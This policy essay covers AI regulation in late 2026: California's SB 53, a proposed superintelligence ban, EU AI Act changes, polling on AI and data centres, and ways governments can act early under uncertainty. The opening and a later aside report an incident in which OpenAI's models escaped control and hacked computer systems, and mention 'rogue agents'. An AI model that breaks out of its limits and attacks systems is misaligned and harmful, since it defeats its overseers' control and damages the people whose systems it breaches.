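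California's legislators correctly anticipated that models might escape control and attack computer systems, but wrongly expected that an incident worth reporting would also be a disaster. A law written ahead of events can fail this way even when the forecast behind it is broadly right.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before its own models broke out, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Mission Local reports that California's attorney general has opened an investigation, and quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI, who argues that the vetoed SB 1047 would have moved the state toward mandatory audits.

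SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but does not require it to review the definition of an incident. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance in other states and countries.

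The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will learn little from them. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the reports without names, but voters who doubt that AI is dangerous may never see the evidence officials rely on.

### A proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is meant to prevent a future in which people cannot control AI far more capable than they are.

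Most of the bill's downside comes from the pause and the precursor rules. If superintelligence is impossible, banning it does no harm, but the country would still lose any useful systems that the other two provisions stopped. A legislator would need to be fairly confident that superintelligence was both possible and close before accepting that loss.

The bill has not become law and will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Casar has since named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that builds better AI.

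The state laws do not slow AI development, but the federal bill would stop part of it. Public opinion seems to lie between the two. CBS News found in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, though answers depend on what respondents think "stop" covers. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds wanted to pause advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Half thought advanced AI very likely to do significant harm to humanity if developed "without proper safeguards", but that wording strongly encourages agreement.

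### One European amendment, two speeds

In July 2026, the European Union amended its AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, 2026). The case for it did not depend on a forecast, because people were already using these apps on classmates and colleagues.

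The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amendment took effect six days before the first of them were due to apply. The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready.

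| Measure | Main requirement | What it guards against | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports | A future catastrophe caused by AI | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with registration and a supervising office | Much the same | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, with independent audits from 2028 | Much the same | Takes effect January 2027 |
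| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence or precursors; a pause | Future loss of human control | Introduced, not passed |
| EU nudification ban | No such apps | Abuse that already happens | Applies |
| EU high-risk duties | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | Unfair or unsafe decisions, some already happening | Postponed |

### Harms people can already see

Politicians seem likely to act more readily against harms that voters can already see. The nudification ban and OpenAI's change of position after the hack both fit this pattern, as does public opinion. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. That was the most common fear, and hacking had been in the news for months. 65% saw a high risk of many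 jobs disappearing, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

The three state laws do not fit, because they deal with catastrophes that have not happened. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not fit either, since the EU postponed them even though researchers had documented bias in hiring software for years.

Cost explains more of the cases. California's law asked large companies to write down and follow what many of them said they already did. Few businesses will publicly defend nudification apps, but the high-risk duties would have fallen on companies in many industries. The superintelligence bill would be by far the most expensive of the six for AI developers, and it has made the least progress. Illinois's audit requirement is a partial exception because outside auditors are expensive, though perhaps not for a company with revenue above $500 million.

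None of the six measures in the table deals with unemployment, although most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and large majorities support retraining. Either explanation could account for this, since job losses from AI are not yet visible in national figures and a large retraining programme would be expensive. Six well-known measures are not enough to show which explanation is better, and finding out would also require studying the bills that failed with little publicity.

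### Broad support and low priority

Support for regulating AI is broad and crosses party lines. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, from August, 59% of respondents wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

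These polls ask people to rate a goal without having to give anything up for it. About eight in ten AP-NORC respondents gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, but about as many did so for protecting workers, and most did for the economy and the environment. When The Argument asked voters to choose their top two issues, only 6% included AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, but people who think so can still vote based on other issues, such as the price of food.

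Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Disapproval of President Trump's handling of AI reached 67%, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The public agrees on the need for rules but not on what they should be. A Fox News poll in May found registered voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act alone.

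When most people support a bill but give it low priority, their support may help it pass but do little to protect its contents. SB 53 is an example. The polls suggest that most Californians would have supported audits and larger fines, but few people follow amendments to a state bill. The business groups that objected did follow them, and legislators made cuts to meet their concerns.

Public feeling about AI seems to be getting stronger. In Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. The Argument's 6% figure predates much of the autumn's news about rogue agents, so it may now be too low. The clearest exception to AI's low priority is opposition to data centres, the large buildings housing the computers that run AI.

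### Opposition to data centres

In a Gallup poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), seven in ten adults opposed an AI data centre near them, 48% strongly, while 7% were strongly in favour. According to TechRadar, an August poll of 2,045 registered voters found that 4% would strongly support a local data centre, down from 13% a year earlier.

The best evidence suggests that people oppose data centres for reasons other than fear of AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, 61% opposed a local data centre, up 12 points from its spring survey. The share expecting AI to affect the country badly stayed at about 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it stayed at 68%. If growing fear of AI were driving the opposition, those figures should have risen too. Electricity bills are not the main reason either. *On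 data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports that many people care more about how a data centre would affect life in their community.

Residents who oppose a data centre can also attend a town council meeting, and the council can refuse a permit. Fortune's article quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose greatest worry about AI is losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He expects the technology to keep evolving and says there is nothing he can do to control it.

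The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that moratoriums, or temporary bans on new construction, are spreading, and that local opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of data centre projects. Because a shortage of data centres would limit the computing power available to AI companies, the moratoriums may do more than any of the state laws to slow AI. Most people say they want AI to slow down, though many supporters of the moratoriums have other reasons for backing them.

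Some protest is not about a local or concrete grievance. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local, and demonstrators stood outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. But the demonstration was small, and the employees see at work what other people have to imagine. The ABC poll is stronger evidence, since about two thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country. Most of them presumably do not live near a proposed site, so dislike of a building next door cannot be their only reason.

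Opposition also differs by party. In a Politico poll reported in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data centre within three miles of home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. Both figures are well below the seven in ten Gallup found, probably because the polls worded the question or the answer choices differently.

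### What officials expect

Legislators and councillors make these decisions, and their expectations resemble the public's more than the experts'. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in spring 2023. The questions covered effects between 2025 and 2050. Of the officials, 48% expected AI to reduce jobs in their own communities and 17% expected it to increase them. For the national economy, 38% expected growth, 24% expected decline and 22% were unsure.

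Officials' views shifted quickly after ChatGPT appeared. The share expecting AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republican officials from 43% to 68%. Hatz and colleagues think further advances are likely to produce further jumps in support. Public opinion in 2026 shows little sign of that so far. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share who think the government is doing too little rose by only five points in a year of rapid progress, and Annenberg's figure did not change between spring and summer. Officials may respond differently, and public support was already high, so it had less room to grow.

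The officials' policy preferences were closer to the economists' than to the public's. Among the officials, 76% supported retraining, while 58% opposed a universal basic income and 24% thought it would help. In the later survey by Karger and colleagues, nearly half of the public supported a basic income. Local officials may be more cautious about a programme of that size because they have to balance budgets.

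Since 2023, senior officials have publicly taken opposite positions on the dangers of AI. California's legislators passed a law that includes loss of control of AI among the dangers it covers. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News, and said after meeting company leaders in September 2026 that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

In the surveys by Hatz and colleagues, 57% of local officials thought their government was unlikely to have to make AI-related policy in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make such decisions. The officials probably had in mind questions such as whether the police should use facial recognition. By 2026, councils across the country were voting on whether to allow data centers.

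## Acting early without a public that expects the change

The state AI laws cost companies little, so legislators could pass them without first persuading voters that a catastrophe was near. A government would find it harder to justify raising taxes now to pay for mass retraining, or halting part of AI development.

1. Legitimate policy answers to citizens.
2. Citizens expect the coming years to look much like the present.
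3. A government that imposes costly measures now, because experts forecast rapid change, therefore has no mandate for them.
4. A government that waits until everyone can see the harm may act too late to prevent it.

Anyone who accepts all four has to choose between a government that oversteps its authority and one that fails to protect people.

The warning about waiting is half of the *Collingridge dilemma*, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, whose members thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from unsealed roads.

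The other half of the dilemma counts against acting early. If the commissioners had legislated on their own forecast, they would have legislated about dust. California's lawmakers made a milder mistake of this kind when their definition of a reportable AI incident left out the hack of Hugging Face. Control is also still possible later, though the delay does harm. American regulators removed lead from petrol, but they began only in the 1970s, about half a century after oil companies added it, and did not finish until 1996, by which time a great many children had breathed it in.

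### Whether citizens expect continuity

The claim that citizens don't expect the change is only partly true. CBS News (2026) found in May that 65% of US adults thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, 18% thought it would increase it, and only 17% expected no effect. Opinion was similar in French-speaking Switzerland, where half of 734 residents surveyed doubted that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, and 14% thought it would (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

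Many people expect their own working lives to continue as they are. In the Swiss survey, 39% thought AI was unlikely to replace or deeply transform their own job or field within five years, and 34% thought it likely. Americans also expect AI's abilities to improve much more slowly than experts do. The argument is therefore weak against measures that address job losses in general, which most voters already expect, and stronger against measures that make sense only if the change comes fast.

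These expectations are also loosely held. When Battiston and colleagues asked people to estimate AI's effect on employment as a number, about two thirds predicted fewer jobs. When people answered in their own words, 37% were pessimistic and 30% did not know or gave an unclassifiable answer. An official who relies on the two-thirds figure is relying partly on guesses that the questionnaire prompted.

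People can also want protection against something they do not expect, as people with fire insurance do. In a survey by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, 79% of Americans, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats, favoured requiring AI programs that make decisions about people to pass a government test before use. Respondents had read arguments on both sides, and between 77% and 84% found the arguments for regulation convincing, including the argument that prevention is better than reacting after significant harm.

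A test like that places no visible burden on ordinary voters, so the missing mandate is a narrower problem than the argument implies. It arises when a measure burdens the people whose consent the government needs and its benefits depend on a pace of change they do not expect.

### By the people, for the people, and in between

"Legitimate policy answers to citizens" can mean several things. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished *input legitimacy*, which comes from doing what citizens want, from *output legitimacy*, which comes from solving their problems. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added *throughput legitimacy*, which depends on the process between input and output: whether officials decide openly, hear the people affected, and can be held to account.

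A payroll tax that pays for retraining before any lay-offs, for example, has input legitimacy if voters elected a party that promised it. It has output legitimacy if displaced workers later find good jobs because of it. If the finance ministry published its forecasts, named the experts who disagreed and disclosed who had paid them, the decision has throughput legitimacy even in the eyes of people who voted against it.

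The four-step argument covers only input legitimacy, which depends on whether a policy reflects what the public wants. A defender of early action can reply that governments also owe people good results, and that voters would not forgive a government that saw mass unemployment coming and did nothing. That is a fair reply, but nobody can yet show that acting early will produce good results. If rapid change never comes, the tax will have paid for retraining that few people needed. Throughput legitimacy depends on how openly and accountably a government makes its decisions, so it is the only kind a government can fully secure when it decides. California's SB 53 was weak on this count because legislators dropped its audits with little public notice.

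In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), Jane Mansbridge describes *anticipatory representation*, in which politicians try to please the voters they will face at the next election, rather than keep the promises they made at the last one, as in the traditional view. Voters' preferences may change between elections. A legislator who votes in 2026 for a retraining fund that polls show voters oppose can be representing her constituents if she correctly foresees that they will be glad of it in 2028.

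Mansbridge saw that trying to win voters' approval at the next election gives politicians a reason to talk to voters between elections, and also a reason to manipulate them. But a legislator gains nothing at the next election from a fund whose benefits appear only in 2035. The incentive to act early also depends on voters later noticing what the government did before the trouble started.

### Voters reward relief and ignore preparation

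Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters notice disaster spending. They matched federal disaster spending in 3,141 counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Within each county, and allowing for national swings, they checked whether the president's party did better when the government had spent more there in the previous three years. They counted *relief*, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, separately from *preparedness*, such as flood defences.

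Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about three quarters of a percentage point there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Given the margin of error, any effect was at most about 15% as large as that of the same proportional increase in relief.

Disaster preparedness was a much better use of money than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in all. These are averages over past projects, and the next project would presumably prevent less, since officials tend to start with the most urgent. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

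Whether voters rewarded spending depended on who received the money. They rewarded relief paid to individuals but gave no credit for relief that paid for shared things like clearing debris. Short memories do not explain the results, because spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Size does not explain them either, since the largest preparedness projects did no better.

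Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals rather than to shared measures, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparation that gives them money directly. This matters for AI because some proposals would make such payments.

The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, concludes instead that legislators underestimate public support for preparation and could win votes with it. Both findings can be right, because a voter may tell a researcher that levees matter and still not know, on election day, that the government has repaired one. Polls on AI regulation also show wide support but little attention.

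A disaster elsewhere can draw public attention to a risk that experts have already warned about. Experts called the levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, to little effect. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, including 67% in Los Angeles County, even though most of the money would go to protecting other areas.

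Concern about the flood defences did not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing them among their top two priorities, and by mid-2008 only 2% of the city's voters called it their top concern. The later question allowed one choice instead of two, which explains only part of the drop. If AI follows this pattern, voters will accept costly prevention for a short period after a visible incident, and politicians who have already drafted a bill will be best able to use that period.

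Politicians may get even less credit for acting early on AI than for preparing for floods. Americans have seen floods, and few doubt that there will be another. Nobody has lived through mass unemployment caused by AI, so a politician who spent money to prevent it would be seeking credit for averting something that many voters had never thought likely.

### When a disagreement about probability matters

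Suppose a measure costs *c* whether or not rapid change occurs, and averts a loss *L* if it does. Someone who gives rapid change a probability *p* expects the measure to save *p* × *L*, so to them it is worth supporting when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. If the measure costs 1, a citizen who puts the probability at 10% would find it worth supporting only if *L* is greater than 10, while an expert who puts it at 20% would need *L* to be greater than only 5.

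| Loss averted | Threshold (*c*/*L*) | Citizen at 10% | Expert at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | Opposes | Opposes |
| 8 | 12.5% | Opposes | Supports |
| 20 | 5% | Supports | Supports |

The expert's estimate of the chance of rapid change is twice the citizen's, but they disagree about the policy only in the middle row. When the loss the policy would prevent is between five and ten times its cost, the policy is worthwhile by the expert's estimate but not by the citizen's. If a cheaper or more effective measure would prevent a loss of more than ten times its cost, the government does not need to settle who is right about AI.

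In practice, the public can rate rapid AI progress as more likely than experts do. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public put the chance of rapid progress at 18.1% on average, and economists put it at 14.0%. On those figures, the two groups would disagree only about measures that would avert losses of about 5.5 to 7 times their cost, which the public would want to adopt and economists would not.

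Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that the measure is fully effective and that it has no value unless rapid change comes. If retraining saves only half of the 8, the threshold doubles to 25%, and the expert no longer supports retraining either. If retraining is worth half its cost in ordinary times, the threshold falls to 6.25%, and the citizen supports it too. Disputes about how well a programme works can therefore matter as much as disputes about AI, and they are easier to settle by experiment.

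The most serious omission is the option to wait. Suppose a government can wait and act once the change is visible. Late action also costs 1, but saves only 6 of the 8. A government that waits loses nothing if no change comes and 3 if it does (the 1 it spends and the 2 it fails to save). Acting now costs 1 either way, so it is better only if the probability of change is above one in three, and the expert at 20% should prefer to wait.

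Now suppose late action saves only 2 of the 8. Waiting then loses 7 if change comes, so acting now is better at any probability above one in seven, or about 14%. The expert should want to start today, even though her forecast is the same, because a late start would save less. Collingridge was worried about how much late action can save, but surveys of the public and experts almost never include questions about it.

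The formula also doesn't account for who pays. A tax on today's workers that protects tomorrow's graduates can easily pass the test even when those workers have good reason to object. The formula also fails for the largest losses. If *L* is human extinction, almost any probability above zero justifies almost any expense. People's estimates of tiny probabilities can shift a millionfold with the wording of the question, so a government should not base its decision on this calculation alone.

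### Deferring to experts, or to the public

One answer to the dilemma is that officials should act on the experts' probability. People already defer to experts on the dose of a medicine, and many democracies let a central bank set interest rates. The record so far gives this approach some support, since the public's forecast of the length of software tasks that AI can complete was the least accurate.

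But expertise covers only part of the calculation. A computer scientist may know better than a bus driver how likely rapid progress is, but not whether the bus driver should pay more tax to guard against it, because that depends on how he weighs his rent against other people's risks. It is sensible to take *p* from experts and *c* and *L* from politics, but this is hard in practice because someone has to choose the experts. Ministers can choose ones who support what they already want to do, such as AI company staff if they want to act or economists if they don't.

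The people closest to the technology are also among the least trusted. In the Swiss survey, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. This makes it harder to win public support for a costly policy that rests on a company's forecast, even if the forecast is good.

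The opposite answer is that officials should defer to the public. Experts disagree widely, many have money or careers at stake, and the eminent signatories of the 1964 memorandum on automation were wrong about mass unemployment. The public will also bear the consequences of any mistake. This argument has some merit, because a government that overrides voters on the advice of experts who turn out to be wrong will have trouble persuading people the next time.

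Deferring to public opinion would still mean taking some action, though. Most Americans want more regulation of AI than they have, and the public supports a job guarantee more than economists do. People who cite public opinion against early action usually mean what the public expects, not what it wants. Its preferences favor action even where its expectations don't, and in a democracy the preferences should count for more. However, Dreksler and colleagues found that people in North America and Europe generally support governing AI but often have only low to middling trust in the companies and governments that would do it.

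### Asking people after they have had time to think

A third group of proposals would have the public decide, but only after it has learned more. Judging by the experiments in which forecasts and politicians' statements changed policy views only slightly or briefly, short texts are not enough. Deliberation requires more effort from people. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll*, in which organisers survey a representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. A control group that does not deliberate answers the same questions. A *citizens' assembly* is usually smaller and lasts longer, and its members write recommendations.

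The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI over two weekends in November 2025. It wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, and 734 people completed its survey. Of these, 177 were willing to attend, and the organisers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted to balance age, sex, education and politics. Participants heard from researchers and two members of parliament, picked five issues, and agreed on 20 proposals.

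The assembly's members asked authorities "to act without delay" and anticipate changes. On work, they wanted the government to tax AI providers that cause lasting job losses and to adapt unemployment insurance. In the survey beforehand, which let people pick up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, preventing unemployment and supporting workers drew only 9.1% of the choices. After four days, preparing the world of work was one of the assembly's five issues. The two results are not a strict before-and-after comparison, but they suggest that people give the subject more weight when they have to think it through.

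The members also left with a more favourable view of AI, and the shift was statistically significant among the 39 who completed the exit survey. They still asked for early action, which suggests that voters don't have to be frightened of AI to accept precautions.

The assembly had no control group, and its hosts had an interest in the outcome. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk, and one of the 20 proposals was for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL as the first example. Members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but one might still expect four days at an AI research centre to make people view AI more favourably.

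American exercises have had better controls but have focused less on timing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on Colorado's law about software that makes decisions on jobs, housing and health care. The poll included 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. These samples are large enough to detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more between the final answers of national participants and controls, and about 18 points or more in Colorado.

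Colorado's legislators did not wait for the public's considered opinion on the state's AI law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes how the law came under pressure from a federal executive order and a lawsuit, and how a working group's proposed replacement became the basis of a new bill. Deliberation can show legislators what informed citizens would accept, but it gives those citizens no power over the outcome.

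In a forum on AI agents that Stanford ran a month later, 503 people in the United States and India initially favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that in discussion they were open to the riskier uses, provided that agents protected privacy or asked for approval before completing an action. Companies have little reason to object to that finding, and Meta, Microsoft and four others collaborated on the forum, although civil society groups vetted the briefing papers.

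Deliberation will not necessarily increase support for early action. Colorado Politics (2026) recounts an example from Fishkin's book *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* in which participants discussed giving every newborn a government bond that would grow in value until the child turned 18. Support among Democrats fell from 62% to 21% once they had considered the cost. Support for mass retraining or a basic income might likewise be lower after deliberation than polls now suggest.

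Scale is the harder problem, because forty Swiss citizens have now thought about AI for four days and millions of others have not. Those millions may see no more reason to trust the forty than to trust a panel of professors, although the lottery makes it likelier that the forty include someone like them. Ireland has the most experience with this problem. It held a citizens' assembly before its 2018 referendum on abortion, which gave every voter a say. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* proposes a permanent assembly for the United Kingdom, which would suit a subject where briefing papers go out of date within a year.

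### Policies that ask less of a forecast

Governments can also choose measures that people with different forecasts agree on. One example is a *trigger*, a rule that starts a programme automatically when a published figure passes a set level. In the earlier example, late action cost 1 and saved 6. If the government pays the 1 only when the trigger fires, the citizen who puts the probability of rapid change at 10% expects to pay 0.1 and save 0.6, while the expert who puts it at 20% expects to pay 0.2 and save 1.2. Both expect savings of six times the cost, so their forecasts matter only in deciding whether it is worth paying to prepare the programme in advance. If preparation costs 0.1, the plan is worthwhile for anyone who puts the probability of rapid change above 2%.

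A sceptic has a further reason to agree, since she expects the bill never to arrive.

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) is built around triggers of this kind, mainly the US unemployment rate. If unemployment reaches about 5%, Anthropic proposes wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs, and grants for training tied to particular employers. At about 10%, it proposes extending unemployment benefits automatically in every state, and it would support rules on how fast firms may replace workers. If unemployment rises above historical peaks, it lists new taxes, including levies on AI use, and a universal basic income as possibilities, but does not yet advocate any of them.

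"Historical peaks" would need a number before it could serve as a trigger, because US unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020 and about 25% in the Great Depression. The order of the steps also suits Anthropic, which proposed it, because the heaviest taxes on AI would come last, when the firms that would pay them might be much richer and harder to tax. But Anthropic accepts that AI companies would owe more if their returns became very large, and it suggests early on that the public should own some of their shares.

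Triggers have a mixed record. The United States has had one for unemployment benefits since 1970, but Anthropic notes that it can activate late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. During the pandemic, many states' computer systems could not handle the volume of claims. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* nonetheless argues for building on unemployment insurance, because it already exists in all 50 states and responds to any kind of shock, whether from AI or a recession. Repairing the states' systems is an early measure that even people with no view about AI could support.

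Unemployment may be the wrong figure to use as a policy trigger. It can miss the clearest harm so far, which is slower hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. Unemployment insurance generally doesn't cover graduates who have never held a job. Anthropic would also track wages, underemployment and labour force participation, and would extend some relief to people who cannot find a first job.

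*Monitoring duties* are meant to produce better figures. Between March 2025 and March 2026, members of Congress introduced six bills to assess or address AI's effects on work, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* lists state proposals as of August 2026, including one in New Jersey that would require employers to give 90 days' notice before laying off more than 25 people because of AI, with penalties of up to $3,000 per worker. California, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Minnesota were considering similar disclosure rules.

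Such reporting duties cost little and are useful whichever forecast proves right. They also make waiting safer, because the government learns sooner when it needs to act. But the state bills would miss much of what is happening, because employers can stop hiring without laying anyone off, or give another reason for layoffs. A duty to report hiring by age and occupation would catch more.

A *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, limits the cost of a false alarm. Suppose the measure that costs 1 and averts 8 spreads its cost evenly over ten years and lapses after three if nothing has happened. It then costs only 0.3 in a world without rapid change, and the probability of rapid change needed to justify it falls from 12.5% to about 4%. This works only if three years are enough to tell whether rapid change is coming. A sunset clause can also end a law that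 is still needed or fail to end one that is not. Congress let its ten-year ban on assault weapons expire in 2004, but it renewed surveillance powers from 2001 several times after the emergency that had justified them.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they can correct if they turn out to be wrong. A government can easily stop a wage insurance pilot, but a universal basic income is hard to end once families have signed leases that depend on it. The same test applies to AI developers. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model whose files the company has published for anyone to download. A government that doubts every forecast has reason to look most closely at steps that are hard to reverse, whoever takes them.

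Some measures don't suit any of these designs. Anthropic also proposes giving every American an investment account, and says this must start before disruption is visible, because accounts need time to grow. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $2,650 in twenty years but only about $1,280 in five, and a trigger that opened the accounts fifteen years later could not recover the lost growth. Unlike most preparedness measures, the accounts would pay voters directly, so they might win votes, which Healy and Malhotra found flood defences do not. But the proposal also resembles the bond for newborns that Democrats discussed and then abandoned.

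Catastrophic risk is the other hard case, because the first visible harm might be the catastrophe. A legislature could tie its trigger for action to what AI can do in tests rather than to damage. But if the length of software tasks models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year. To get a year's warning before models could do month-long tasks (about 160 working hours), a legislature would have had to set its trigger at 16 hours, which models passed during 2026.
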